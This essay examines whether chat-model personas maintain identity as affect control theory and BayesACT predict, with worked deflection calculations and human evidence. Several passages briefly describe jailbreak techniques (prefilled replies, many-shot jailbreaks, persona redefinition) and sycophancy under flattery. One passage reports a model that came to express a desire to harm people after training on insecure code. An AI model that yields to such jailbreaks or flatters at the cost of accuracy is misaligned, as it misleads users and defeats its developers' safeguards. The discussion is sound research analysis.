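# Do language model personas maintain identity the way affect control theory predicts humans do?

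## The question, and why a theory of people might apply to chat models

Affect control theory is a mathematical theory of social behaviour set out by the sociologist David Heise in the late 1970s. Its central claim is that people act to keep events consistent with the feelings their culture attaches to their identities. A judge, for example, does what feels judge-like and tries to correct events that don't fit the role. Chat models, the language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, also present a character to users. They sometimes keep that character under pressure and sometimes lose it, and it is an open question whether Heise's theory describes how.

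A user asks a chat model to play a strict Latin tutor and submits a translation full of mistakes. The model, in role, marks the mistakes and asks for another attempt. The user tries flattery, saying that nobody has ever explained the ablative so well and that such a good teacher can surely see the translation deserves full marks. When that fails, the user calls the tutor a fraud who barely knows Latin. Finally, the user says that the model is an old school friend, not a tutor, and that friends don't grade each other's homework.

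A human tutor would probably enjoy the compliment and go on correcting. The insult might sting, and the tutor would probably become a little sterner, perhaps showing off the grammar they supposedly lack. The last move would mostly puzzle them, because people do not become someone else when a student says so. People do sometimes come to see a situation differently, though, and after enough of this the tutor might start to see the user as a nuisance rather than a student. A chat model may respond in the same way, or it may give full marks at the first compliment, or become the school friend without protest.

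### Affect control theory in outline

*Affect Control Theory*, a 2006 handbook chapter by Robinson, Smith-Lovin and Wisecup, traces Heise's theory to earlier work on the measurement of meaning, on how people form impressions, and on perception as a control process. In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood measured meaning by having people rate words between pairs of opposed adjectives, a method he called the semantic differential. Three scales captured people's reactions to a very wide range of concepts. They were evaluation (good or bad), potency (powerful or weak) and activity (lively or quiet), and together they make up what affect control theorists call EPA space. Middle-class Americans, for example, rate a father as somewhat good, quite powerful and moderately lively, and an employee as nearer the middle on all three.

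The scales leave out a lot of meaning. "Winner" and "hero" get similar ratings, although a winner beats rivals and a hero rescues people. But using the same scales for people, acts, settings and moods let Heise measure how far an event has moved someone from where they ought to be.

In this theory, an identity is the social label a person holds in a situation (tutor, nurse, thief) together with its EPA profile. Researchers have collected average ratings for a few thousand words. *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) puts a professor at 1.7 for evaluation, 1.8 for potency and 0.5 for activity, and a student at 1.8, 0.7 and 1.2, where zero is neutral. The two are about equally nice, but the student is livelier and the professor much more powerful. If a strict tutor's profile is like a professor's, a tutor who gives out full marks on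 request departs from it mostly by losing potency, and is still pleasant.

Heise called these stable profiles fundamental sentiments, and events pull impressions away from them. Robinson and colleagues ask the reader to picture a boss browbeating an employee at an office party. The scene barely changes anyone's idea of bosses in general, but it makes this boss seem nastier than a boss should. The gap between the impression and the fundamental sentiment is called the deflection, and the theory has an exact formula for it. On Heise's account, people act on this gap much as a thermostat acts on the difference between a room's temperature and its setting. They compare how an event has made everyone involved seem with how everyone ought to seem, and choose their next act to reduce the deflection.

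Heise (1997), on his website *Affect Control Theory*, proposed that people who fail to maintain the right feelings by acting will revise their view of the situation instead. For example, if a nurse abandons a patient, no later action would fully repair the impression by the theory's calculations, and observers may well decide that this person was never much of a nurse. Changing the label in this way, called relabelling, reduces the deflection.

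Two of the tutor's three trials, flattery and insult, push the impression away from its setting, as an open window cools a heated room. The third, telling the tutor that it is a school friend, is an attempt to change the setting itself. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to do what it would normally refuse, are also attempts to change the setting.

Affect control theory predicts that people act to confirm their identities, even when a more flattering view of them feels better. Robinson and colleagues give the example of a novice who feels elated when an expert compliments them, but may then act in a way that lowers the expert's opinion to one more fitting for a novice. A 1992 experiment by Robinson and Smith-Lovin supports this prediction. They recruited undergraduates with either high or low social self-esteem, had them read a passage from *Jonathan Livingston Seagull*,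 and gave them feedback from two supposed raters. Praise pleased everyone, but when the students chose which rater to deal with next, those with low self-esteem preferred the one who had thought poorly of them.

That result distinguishes the theory from a simpler one in which people just seek approval. The difference matters for chat models because they have a reputation for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice). A tutor persona that seeks approval would give in to a flatterer, while one that maintains its identity should not. However, the experiment concerned people's settled views of themselves, so it is weaker evidence about a role that someone took on ten minutes ago.

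### What a persona is in a chat model

A chat model acquires its characters in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict what comes next in a large collection of books, articles, code and forum posts. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, that predicting such text well requires understanding the characters in it. If Linda asks David for a reference in a story, unaware that he wants the same job, the network has to represent what each of them wants and knows to continue the story well. Developers then train the network further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing replies that are helpful, accurate and thoughtful. This post-training gives the model its Assistant persona, the default character that most users meet. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links that persona to a direction in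 the model's internal activity and describes the model's position along it as somewhat fragile.

A persona is the character that a language model presents in a conversation, whether it comes from training or a prompt. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines it more behaviourally, as a consistent set of tendencies across responses, and distinguishes it from the system prompt, the standing instructions that may produce it. The distinction matters because a system prompt can instruct a model to be a strict tutor for a whole conversation without the model ever acting like one.

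Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *From Persona to Personalization*, a survey of role-playing systems, that a prompt as short as "You are a mathematician" is enough to assign an occupation. Personas of well-known individuals draw on books and biographies, and others develop from a particular user's data. A Socrates who tutors one person in philosophy would combine all three. For occupations and other broad groups, the model relies on what they call statistical stereotypes. The Latin tutor, for example, has no biography, so the model uses what people generally associate with strict tutors. These stereotypes are rather close to what Heise meant by sentiments.

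A model playing a tutor also has an underlying Assistant persona with its own profile, presumably very nice and not especially powerful. If the model awards full marks, it may have failed to maintain the tutor's identity or succeeded in maintaining the Assistant's. People in roles face this ambiguity less sharply. Anyone who applies affect control theory to the exchange must first decide which identity the model is expected to maintain.

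### Why the theory might carry over

Affect control theory relies on sentiments that people in a culture share. An EPA profile averages the ratings of many people, who presumably learned these sentiments largely from how those around them talk and write, and language models are trained on a great deal of that writing. The theory's events are also easy to put into text, because Heise described each one as an actor doing something to someone. Much of the evidence about people comes from asking them to imagine such events. In a 1995 study that Robinson and colleagues describe, Heise and Calhan had students imagine themselves in 128 situations, such as flattering a professor, and report what they felt. A chat model's social interactions are in text, so it is at less of a disadvantage under this theory than it would be under one built on faces or tone of voice.

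*Learning affective meanings that derives the social behavior using Bidirectional Encoder Representations* (2022) already uses BERT, an early language model, to learn the affective meanings that the theory needs. Language models also seem to represent emotional content before developers train them to be assistants. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), a simple classifier detected emotional content in the internal activity of base models, which have had only pretraining, as accurately as in their post-trained versions.

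The sentiments people share differ between countries, so the theory's simulation program has separate dictionaries for the United States, Japan, Germany and elsewhere. They can also differ between two churches in one country. When Smith-Lovin and Douglass collected ratings from a Unitarian congregation and from one founded to serve gay people, the Unitarians rated gay identities as much worse and weaker than the other congregation did. If a model is trained on all of these cultures, it is not obvious which culture's sentiments about a tutor it would have.

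The other reason to expect transfer is that a chat model may behave like a character whom human psychology fits, even if that psychology does not fit the network. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training selects and refines a character from among those the network learned in pretraining. In the formal version of their persona selection model, pretraining gives the network a probability distribution over the characters that the Assistant might be. Each training example then raises the probability of characters that would have given that reply and lowers the probability of the rest. On this view, one should predict an AI assistant's behaviour by asking what the Assistant character would do. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, compares this to discussing the psychology of Hamlet, which makes sense although Hamlet is not real.

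The best-known evidence comes from a model that researchers trained to write insecure code in response to simple requests. The model also began to express a desire to harm people, but this wider change did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The pattern makes sense if training works by inference about character, because someone who slips vulnerabilities into another person's program is quite possibly malicious, whereas someone who writes them on request is only following instructions. In a more direct case, *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that models trained on stories took on the behaviour of whichever human character most resembled an assistant. Similar transfer occurred for other personas assigned by a system prompt, as the tutor's persona is.

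None of this is evidence for affect control itself. The argument also requires that people behave as Heise supposed, and that enough of this behaviour survives in writing for a network to reproduce it in a character. On its own, the persona selection model supports the opposite prediction just as well, because it treats the conversation as further evidence about who the Assistant is. It explains many-shot jailbreaks this way. They pile up examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, which is overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. A model that updated on the conversation like this would drop the strict tutor persona once the transcript held enough indulgent replies, whereas affect control theory predicts that it would try to restore the persona.

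Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They leave open the possibility that a model learns a "router" in post-training, a simple mechanism that switches between personas to serve a goal that none of the personas has, such as keeping the user engaged. Such a model could supply a new tutor whenever the old one became unwelcome, without any part of it maintaining an identity. Anthropic also says that assistants may become less persona-like as post-training grows longer and more intensive.

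### How a persona could hold without any control

A more basic worry is that a persona can stay the same without any comparison or correction, because text tends to continue as it began. If the tutor's first three replies are strict, the most likely fourth reply is also strict. Marks and colleagues describe a common jailbreak that relies on this tendency. The attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as a cheerful agreement to help, and the model goes on to help.

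*Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) shows how hard it is to separate the explanations. The experimenters had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then evaluate him. The average rating was 1.04 after a favourable essay, −1.03 after a hostile one and about zero after a control essay. In people, psychologists attribute shifts like this to a need for consistency. But the experimenters concede that a favourable essay in the model's context may just make favourable text more likely afterwards. They therefore varied whether GPT-4o had an apparent choice of which essay to write. Free choice alters the effect in people, and apparent choice altered it in GPT-4o too. Simply continuing the essay's tone would not obviously produce that difference. Still, a network that had learned how people talk after choosing their own words might give the same result without checking anything against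 a standard.

A persona can also look steady because it barely responds to the situation. A tutor that answered flattery and abuse in exactly the same tone would be stable, but it would not be controlling anything. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) notes that in people, most of the variation in trait-related behaviour occurs within the same person from one moment to the next. The evidence on models is mixed. The paper cites one study in which models with assigned personas failed to track such changes in context, and another in which a single personality prompt was expressed differently in four conversational settings.

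A persona overriding a task doesn't settle the question either. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) treats a persona as a soft instruction that can compete with default helpfulness. When given a librarian persona and a programming task, one model followed the persona over the task and another did not. The experiment recorded only that outcome, which several explanations predict equally well, including affect control, heavier training in role-play, and a stronger tendency to obey persona text.

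Identity maintenance differs from continuation because it predicts a response that makes up for the disturbance. Robinson and colleagues give the example of an employee who corrects the boss. Affect control theory ordinarily predicts that an employee will agree with the boss or obey. After the correction, it predicts an act closer to admiring the boss, which is more deferential than usual. Likewise, a strict tutor who has just conceded an unearned mark should be sterner in the next reply than if nothing had happened. Under continuation, the tutor should instead be softer, because one soft reply makes another more likely.

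Heise's loop has five parts, and a chat model might have some of them without the others: stored sentiments about what a tutor is like; impressions formed from events, so that an insult changes how the tutor seems; a comparison of the two; a corrective action that reduces the difference between them, called deflection; and a revised identity when no action can reduce it. Researchers have tested stored sentiments and impression formation directly in language models. As of December 2026, no published study measures deflection turn by turn in a model's own persona, so the evidence on comparison, correction and revision is indirect and comes from experiments with other purposes.

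## How deflection is calculated, and how well it predicts people

Heise wrote affect control theory as a set of equations, so researchers can calculate its predictions. A researcher specifies who is present and what one of them has just done. The equations then give numbers for how everyone now seems, how large the deflection is, and what sort of act would reduce it most. Heise's simulation program, Interact, represents nurses and tutors only by the average ratings that people give them.

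### From sentiments to impressions

In the theory's terms, the person on the receiving end of an event is the object. Actor, behaviour and object each have an evaluation, a potency and an activity, so every event starts with nine fundamental sentiments:

f = (Ae, Ap, Aa, Be, Bp, Ba, Oe, Op, Oa)

The capital letter stands for actor, behaviour or object and the small letter for evaluation, potency or activity. Values run by convention from −4.3 to 4.3. A second list, τ (tau), holds the nine matching transient impressions, and the impression-formation equations give its new values after an event:

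τ′ = M G(f, τ)

G is a list containing a constant, the individual ratings, and products of ratings, such as how good the behaviour is multiplied by how good the object is. The ratings for the two people are the impressions left by the previous event, while those for the behaviour are its fundamental sentiment. M is a table of coefficients with nine rows, one for each impression. At the start of an encounter there is no previous event, so τ equals f. This gives the simpler version of the formula in *Friend or Foe* (Joseph and Morgan, 2021), which compares models of how people label one another.

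To estimate the coefficients, researchers ask people to rate words for people and acts in isolation, then to rate the same people and acts in short event descriptions, and regress the second set of ratings on the first. The results are fairly stable across samples. *Impressions from events* (Smith-Lovin, 2016), a reprint of the 1987 study behind the standard American equations, compared its results with two earlier American studies and with studies of Belfast school pupils and of educated Egyptians and Lebanese. Evaluation worked in strikingly similar ways in all of them. *Arabic Impression Change* (Kriegel, 2013) found little variation between individual Arabic speakers and no need for separate equations for subgroups, although the potency of a behaviour had different effects in Arabic than in English.

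One equation shows what the rest are like. Heise (2002), in *Using Interact*, a tutorial for the program, prints all the coefficients that predict how good an actor will seem to American men after an event. Without the smallest terms, it reads:

Ae′ = 0.44 Ae + 0.41 Be + 0.13 (Be × Oe) − 0.10 Ba − 0.25

An actor therefore seems good if they were good to begin with and do something good and fairly quiet. The product of Be and Oe adds to the actor's rating when the act suits its target. The product is positive for kindness to a good person and also for harshness to a bad one, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive. It is negative for kindness to a bad person, so it subtracts from the rating.

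The first two coefficients are nearly equal, so how good someone seems depends about as much on what they have just done as on how good they seemed before. Impressions are therefore easy to disturb and, up to a point, easy to repair.

### A nurse shouts at a patient

Mostafavi and Porter (2021), in *How emoji and word embedding helps to unveil emotional transitions*, use the example of a nurse who shouts at a patient. They rate shouting at someone −1.08 for evaluation (rather bad), 0.85 for potency (somewhat powerful) and 1.89 for activity (very lively). Their equation, whose coefficients differ slightly from Heise's, also uses the nurse's evaluation (1.65) and the patient's evaluation (0.90) and potency (−0.69). With these values, it works out as follows.

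| Part of the equation | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −0.26 |
| Nurses are good | 0.41 × 1.65 | +0.68 |
| Shouting is bad | 0.42 × −1.08 | −0.45 |
| Shouting is lively | −0.10 × 1.89 | −0.19 |
| A bad act towards a good person | 0.12 × −1.08 × 0.90 | −0.12 |
| Nine smaller terms together | | −0.30 |
| How good the nurse now seems | | −0.65 |

The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding, but the total matches the −0.65 that Mostafavi and Porter report. They label it the nurse's activity, which must be a slip, since the coefficients are from an actor-evaluation equation and a shouting nurse surely seems more active than usual, not less. The small terms account for almost half of the total.

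Eight more equations of the same kind give the other impressions. According to Mostafavi and Porter, the nurse seems more active than other nurses, and the patient seems less powerful than before.

Deflection adds up the gaps between the two lists:

D = Σ wᵢ (fᵢ − τᵢ)²

The weights w let some gaps count more than others, but *Affect Control Processes* (Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali, 2013) notes that researchers usually set them all to 1. Because the gaps are squared, one large gap adds more to the deflection than several small ones with the same total. With weights of 1, a two-point gap on one scale adds 4, while one-point gaps on two scales add 2 altogether.

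The nurse's evaluation has fallen from 1.65 to −0.65, and squaring that gap of 2.30 adds 5.29 to D. The other eight squared gaps cannot be negative, so D is at least 5.29. Robinson and colleagues calculate 2.0 for an employee who corrects a boss and 19.0 for a nurse who abandons a patient. The comparison is rough because they used a particular dictionary and set of equations, but shouting at a patient appears to fall between these two events.

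### Choosing the next act

The theory predicts what the nurse will do next by solving for the behaviour that minimises D. The impressions of the two people are now known, and the unknowns are the behaviour's evaluation, potency and activity. With the people fixed, each impression equation is linear in those three unknowns, so D is a quadratic function of them. Setting its three partial derivatives to zero gives three linear equations with one solution, which is the profile of the ideal act. The program Interact then searches its dictionary for verbs with similar profiles. In Heise's tutorial, the ideal act of a friend towards a woman has the profile 2.3, 1.3 and 0.3, and the program's first suggestion is "please".

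A full solution for the nurse needs all nine equations, but the evaluation equation alone gives a good idea of it. If the patient's profile is unchanged and the next act is neutral in potency and activity, an act with an evaluation of 1.8 would have kept the nurse exactly as good as a nurse should be before the shouting. Afterwards, it would take an act of about 4.3, the top of the scale. The real optimum is less extreme, because the theory also counts deflection in the behaviour and in the patient, and an extremely kind act would increase both. It should still be much kinder than a nurse's usual behaviour, and probably quiet. Soothing the patient fits, since Heise classes soothing as good, powerful and quiet.

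A single kind act only partly restores the impression of the nurse. On the same simplified assumptions, an act with an evaluation of 2 raises it from −0.65 to 0.48. A second such act raises it to 1.12, and a third to 1.49, still a little short of 1.65. Heise describes a similar recovery in an invented scene between two friends. Janet is sick at heart after a row with her boyfriend, becomes merely melancholy when Mary comforts her, and feels relieved after amusing Mary in return. They would need a few more exchanges before the effects of the row had gone. Affect control theory therefore predicts that a disturbance produces unusually strong compensation, which fades as the impression recovers.

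Either person in an interaction can make the repair. An employee who has corrected a boss can make up for it with deference. Robinson and colleagues calculate that this lowers the potency of the best next act from 0.03 to −0.37. The boss could also restore order by instructing, reassuring or counselling the employee. An observer who watches only one party to a conversation may therefore miss the repair.

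### When no act is enough

When no behaviour in the dictionary can resolve the deflection, as with the nurse who abandons a patient, the theory relabels the actor. It uses the same deflection formula but holds the behaviour fixed and solves for a different identity. The best-fitting identity for someone who abandons a patient has a profile of −2.34, 0.00 and −0.69, which is closest to the word "malcontent".

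Observers can also redefine the scene in other ways. If the nurse explains that the patient had asked for solitude, they can reclassify the act as accommodating the patient, and the profile for that act (2.02, 1.06, −0.17) suits a nurse well. They could also decide that the patient was the sort of person whom nurses abandon. The equations give such a person an activity of 5.85, which is beyond the end of the scale, and the nearest available identities are outlaw, gangster and mobster. The theory can therefore predict that people will blame a victim, but in this case no available identity closely matches the calculated profile.

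Mostafavi and Porter add that people usually redefine the behaviour before they redefine anyone's identity. For example, they will more readily reinterpret an insult as a joke than a friend as an enemy. Anyone testing whether participants relabel a person should therefore first rule out a change in how the participants understood the act.

In this theory, emotion reflects the gap between a person's identity and the impression events create of them. Robinson and colleagues show that the equation for how pleasant an emotion feels reduces roughly to 2t − f, where t is the impression of oneself and f is the fundamental sentiment for one's identity. This equals t + (t − f), the impression plus the amount by which it exceeds or falls short of the fundamental sentiment. For the shouting nurse, the result is −2.95, a very unpleasant feeling. If events had confirmed the nurse's identity perfectly,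 it would be 1.65.

Deflection, not emotion, causes people to repair an identity. An expert's praise can delight a novice and still produce deflection, so people may act to repair an identity even when they feel good. But others use the emotion a person displays to judge which identity that person has. In *Emotion Display as a Strategy for Identity Negotiation*, Robinson and Smith-Lovin found that showing an emotion that suits a harmful act, such as remorse, can limit the damage to the actor's identity. A nurse who looks stricken after shouting, for example, still seems like a nurse to others.

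### Four signatures of deflection control

People stay consistent for many reasons, including habit, instructions, a wish for approval and a general preference for being nice. The formulas imply four patterns, and these simpler explanations together do not predict all four.

Affect control theory predicts that people correct flattering deflections as well as insulting ones. D contains squared differences, so an impression one point too good counts as much as one a point too bad. In the simplified nurse calculation, a nurse usually needs an act of about 1.8 to restore the normal impression. A nurse who seems a point too bad needs an act of about 2.7, and one who seems a point too good needs a noticeably cooler act, about 1.1. Someone seeking approval would correct only the bad impression.

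The theory also predicts that people will defend bad identities, so a villain who has been made to seem kind should do something villainous. This is because the formula measures only the distance from f, whether f is positive or negative. Heise illustrates this with a simulation of *Dracula*. A vampire has a very bad and powerful identity, and after Dracula unnerves his guest, Harker, the program predicts that Dracula will bind, obstruct or confine him. In the novel, Harker discovers at about this point that he is a prisoner. Heise chose which events to enter, so the match illustrates the prediction but doesn't test it.

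Larger deflections should produce larger corrections. If we keep only the largest terms of the evaluation equation, the next act must have a goodness of (f − c − 0.41t) / 0.42, where f is the actor's fundamental goodness, c is a constant and t is how good the actor currently seems. Because 0.41 / 0.42 is close to 1, each point of goodness the actor has lost requires an act about one point kinder. A fixed habit would produce the same response whatever had happened, while a tendency to continue the same behaviour would produce the opposite slope, with worse behaviour following bad behaviour.

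The last signature is that people relabel someone when correction fails. They should repair small and moderate disturbances, but very large or persistent ones should change their view of who someone is. A person who drifted with events would change identity gradually from the start, without resisting first, while one who followed a rule would never change it.

None of the four is decisive on its own. A modest person might play down compliments out of politeness, and an actor with a script will defend a villain's identity very well. The third is probably the hardest to produce by accident, because it requires behaviour to move against the disturbance by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance.

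### What people do

*Selective interaction as a strategy for identity maintenance* tests the first two signatures together. In this 1992 experiment, students with low social self-esteem preferred their critic. The experimenters varied the order of the praise and criticism. Robinson and colleagues add that the self-esteem scale mostly covered public speaking and self-presentation and did not correlate with depression. This makes it harder to attribute the result to low mood in general.

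Heise reports a laboratory experiment that tests the theory's central claim, that people act to restore their identities, more directly than studies of whose company people choose. An actress playing a nasty secretary left participants feeling deflated. Each participant then met a second actor, whom the experimenters introduced as either a fellow student or a delinquent. Participants overcame their low mood and behaved pleasantly towards the fellow student, but not towards the delinquent. The same actor played both roles, so the difference must come from the label, since a bad mood that merely carried over would have affected both meetings. Good manners might explain some of the result, though, because people have reasons to be polite to fellow students besides repairing an identity.

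The psychologist Tobias Schröder tested the theory's predictions about what people say, using participants who acted as leaders in a computer-simulated business game. Hoey and colleagues, including Schröder, write that the principle of minimising deflection explained what the leaders said. They make the same claim for nonverbal displays between pairs of people and for turn-taking in small groups. This evidence is more persuasive than a questionnaire because it concerns behaviour during an ongoing interaction.

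Other studies test whether people think low-deflection events are likely. Smith-Lovin and Douglass, whose two congregations disagreed about gay identities, wrote sixty short events involving gay and religious people. Twenty used behaviours from simulations with the gay congregation's sentiments, twenty used behaviours from simulations with the Unitarians' sentiments, and twenty used behaviours chosen at random. Seven members of the gay congregation rated how likely each event was, and they found the events based on their own group's sentiments more likely than those based on the Unitarians'. The panel was small, but the result is hard to get from common sense alone, because the equations were the same for both groups and only the sentiment ratings differed.

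The evidence on emotion covers many more situations. In the study with 128 imagined events, the student acted in half and someone else acted on the student in the other half. When Heise and Weir later compared the emotions students reported with the predicted ones, the two were usually close and rarely far apart. In a series of mock court cases, Robinson, Smith-Lovin and Olga Tsoudis varied the emotions of the defendant or the victim. Students gave lighter sentences to defendants who showed remorse. The theory predicts this because a fundamentally good person would feel remorse after a harmful act.

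Relabelling has support from fieldwork. Linda Francis observed two support groups, one for divorced people and one for the bereaved, whose members saw themselves as failures or as responsible for a partner's suffering. The group leaders encouraged better identities for the members and helped to relabel the former partners more negatively, so that the story became one of a bad person hurting a good one. They did not work directly on the members' bad feelings. This fits the theory well, but the leaders were deliberately changing other people's views, and the theory also claims that people relabel by themselves.

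Graded correction is the signature with the least direct support. Neither the experiment with the two raters nor the one with the nasty secretary increased the disturbance step by step to see whether the response grew in proportion. Hoey and colleagues say that many studies have found people less likely to perform acts that produce more deflection. That relation is graded, but it concerns which acts people choose, not how strongly they make up for a disturbance.

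### Burke's identity control theory

Affect control theory is closely related to identity control theory, which the sociologist Peter Burke set out in 1991. Both use William Powers's idea of a control loop to explain how people act to keep perceived meanings close to a reference level. They differ on what people compare and whose identity people protect.

In Burke's theory, people compare how they think others see them with their own standard for an identity. In Heise's affect control theory, they try to maintain the whole situation, including the other person's identity and the meaning of what each of them does. Robinson, Smith-Lovin and Zhao (2020), in *The role of the other*, describe affect control theory as having a somewhat more elaborate account of how interaction partners matter. If a tutor praises a lazy student too highly, Burke's theory need not register any change in the tutor's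 own standing, at least until the student's opinion of the tutor changes. In Heise's theory, the student's inflated image adds to the deflection immediately.

Burke also measures identities differently from Heise, who rates everything on the same three cultural scales. Burke uses scales specific to a role and the meanings an individual attaches to it. A researcher following Burke might ask how strict a particular tutor means to be. EPA space has no scale for strictness, which shows up only as some mixture of high potency and moderate evaluation. The cultural scales let researchers model events between any two identities, but they miss some of what makes a role distinctive.

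Burke and Heise disagree most sharply about emotion. According to Burke, any mismatch is stressful and unpleasant, even a flattering one, and confirmation feels good even if the identity is bad. Heise's equations predict that excessive praise feels good and that confirmation of a bad identity feels bad. Robinson and colleagues report evidence on both sides. Jan Stets found that people who received more reward than they expected felt better, as Heise would predict. Burke and Michael Harrod found that newly married people whose spouses rated them more highly than they rated themselves had more negative emotions. The results may differ because an inflated opinion is more troublesome in a spouse than in a stranger, but neither theory obviously predicts this.

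This disagreement matters less to people testing chat models than to sociologists. Both theories predict that a flattered person will try to correct the impression, and an observer can see such corrections in a transcript. The model's reports of what it feels would mainly help in choosing between the theories.

### Where the predictions fail

Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that research on people has concentrated on evaluation, almost to the exclusion of potency and activity. This gap matters for cases like the strict tutor's, where giving in to flattery mainly reduces potency. We also know less about how much of people's behaviour the theory explains than about whether its predictions point in the right direction. The emotions it predicts are encouragingly close to those people report, but the reports are about imagined events, and people may report what they think one ought to feel.

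Cultural averages are also imprecise. In the dictionary that Heise describes, about 25 men and 25 women rated each word, and he treats differences between men and women of less than about 0.8 as too small to matter. A professor and a student differ by only 1.1 in potency. A small deflection calculated for a single exchange may therefore be noise. Someone with an unusual idea of what professors are like will maintain that idea rather than the average.

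Three numbers also don't capture how roles relate to one another. Joseph and Morgan quote a published simulation in which two agents settled on the identities "conservative" and "great grandmother", which may suit each other in feeling but make little sense as a pair. Researchers usually address this by filtering the dictionary by social institution, so that only medical roles appear in a hospital, but Joseph and Morgan show that this can also fail. With a strict filter, a model would predict that a doctor is more likely to punch a patient than a trespasser, because patients are the people doctors deal with. People evidently use feelings and knowledge of roles together. When Joseph and Morgan combined both in one model, it predicted people's choices of label with a mean absolute error of 10.9%, which they describe as a 100% improvement over earlier models, including affect control theory.

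Kelly (2016), in *Discordantly Meaningful*, found a similar problem in an experiment with three conditions. Participants' ratings contradicted the predictions of the affect control equations and agreed with a newer version of the theory that includes social institutions. The equations can also produce odd results. The documentation for *inteRact*, an R package that runs them, lists ten randomly assembled events. An artist who likes a newcomer gets a deflection of 12.2 and the new label "mafioso", while a street musician who glorifies a mugger gets only 1.86. The example may contain an error, but a researcher who ran thousands of events through such a program without reading them would not notice.

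Before deflection can be calculated, someone has to code the interaction as a series of events. Mostafavi and Porter do this for an imagined chat between a customer and a sales bot, coding "Take your time" as agreeing with someone and a question about a late order as grousing. Much of the result depends on these choices, and the deflection would probably have been lower if they had coded the late-order question as simply asking. Coding mostly leaves out tone, irony and gestures such as an eye-roll during a polite remark, although extended versions of the theory can add settings and modifiers. A long reply from a chat model may also praise, correct and instruct the user in one paragraph, and it is not obvious which of these to code as the act.

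The original equations also require everyone's identity to be specified at the start. Interact can simulate two people who define the situation differently, but each starts with a definite view of everyone's identity and keeps it until a relabelling replaces it. People are often unsure of these identities, and BayesACT, the probabilistic version of the theory, treats an identity as an estimate that each event can change.

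## BayesACT: identity as a changing estimate

In BayesACT, an observer assigns probabilities to a person's possible identities and revises them as the person acts. *Disruption of Social Orders in Societal Transitions as Affective Control of Uncertainty* (Hoey and Schröder, 2022) gives the example of a woman in a white coat on a hospital ward. An observer might assign 0.45 to "doctor" and 0.34 to "intern", and divide the rest between "nurse" and "patient". If she gives orders, "doctor" becomes more likely, because giving orders suits a powerful identity.

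Schröder, Hoey and Rogers point out in *Modeling Dynamic Identities and Uncertainty in Social Interactions* that the cultural meaning of an identity such as "doctor" is very stable, yet people constantly renegotiate who they are to one another, sometimes dramatically. The original affect control theory accounts well for the stability, but it cannot describe a tutor who is only beginning to wonder whether a student is serious.

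### The parts of the model

Hoey and colleagues built BayesACT as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical model of an agent that must act without seeing the true state of the world. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible states, called its belief, and updates it after every observation.

In BayesACT, the hidden state consists of the fundamental sentiments, the transient impressions, and the facts of the situation, such as whose turn it is or how much a student knows. The sentiments and impressions cover the agent, the other person and the latest behaviour. The agent observes some of the facts and gets noisy evidence of what the other person did, but it never directly observes any identity, including its own.

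Each act has a practical part and an affective part. A tutor can set the same exercise by commanding the student to do it (−0.1, 1.3, 1.6 in EPA space) or by suggesting it (1.8, 1.4, 0.8), which is much nicer and about as powerful. The last component is a reward with two terms. One falls as deflection rises, and the other measures progress towards a practical goal, such as helping the student pass an exam. The original theory has only the first term. With both, a tutor may accept some deflection to help the student pass, although Hoey and colleagues leave open how to weight the two terms.

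### From deflection to probability

BayesACT turns deflection into a statement about what is likely. If every gap between sentiments and impressions counts equally, the formula is:

φ(f, τ) ∝ exp(−D / α)

Here φ is a potential, a number that is larger for more probable states, and D is the deflection. The parameter α (alpha) determines how strongly the affect control principle applies. At the default value of 1, a state with a deflection of 2 is about 20 times as probable as one with a deflection of 5. At 10, it is only 1.35 times as probable, so a large α means weak affect control. (Hoey and Schröder's later version reverses this scale, and a larger alpha there means stronger control.)

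The second parameter, β (beta), governs how easily identities move. If a is the agent's own identity, c is the other person's, and a prime marks the new value, then the probability of a new set of sentiments is:

Pr(f′ | f, τ) ∝ exp(−D / α − (a′ − a)² / βₐ² − (c′ − c)² / β꜀²)

The first term favours low deflection, and the other two penalise any change of identity. Hoey and colleagues call β "identity inertia", which is slightly confusing because identities change more easily when β is larger. The default β is 0.01 for both people.

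The nurse whose evaluation fell from 1.65 to −0.65 after shouting at a patient shows what this does. On a single scale, with the behaviour settled, the most probable new identity is a weighted average of the old identity f and the impression t:

f′ = (αf + β²t) / (α + β²)

With the default settings, an observer's estimate of how good this nurse fundamentally is falls by only about 0.0002. With β at 0.5 it falls to 1.19, and with β at 1 it falls halfway, to 0.50. An observer with a low β still thinks this is a nurse and so expects a repair, while one with a high β has partly accepted that this is a worse sort of person and sees less to repair.

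In BayesACT, repair and relabelling therefore happen at the same time, and the sizes of α and β determine how much of each occurs. According to Hoey and colleagues, beliefs about identity shift to accommodate the deflection when β is much larger than α. When β is much smaller, identities stay constant and the deflection remains.

### The original theory as a special case

If everyone's identity is certain and fixed, and nobody has any goal besides low deflection, the only unknown is the next act. Setting the derivative of the exponent with respect to that act to zero gives exactly Heise's equation for the ideal behaviour. Holding the behaviour fixed and solving for an identity in the same way gives his relabelling equations.

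Hoey and colleagues derived this algebraically, then ran BayesACT and Interact side by side and got the same sentiments and actions from both. The evidence for Heise's theory therefore also supports BayesACT under these restrictions. BayesACT's additions, such as the value of β or the weight on practical goals, need separate evidence.

### One update of the belief

The impression equations multiply ratings together, so no simple formula describes the belief after an event. Hoey and colleagues approximate it with a few hundred samples, each a complete guess about the situation. The user might be an earnest student in one sample and a heckler in another.

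In one exchange, a tutoring program would use its current belief to pick an act, then wait for the user's reply. It then draws a fresh set of samples from its current ones, copying the more probable ones more often. For each sample, it draws slightly changed identities and a predicted reply from the distribution above, works out the resulting impressions, and updates the facts of the situation. It weights each sample by how closely the predicted reply matches the real one, and the weighted samples become its new belief.

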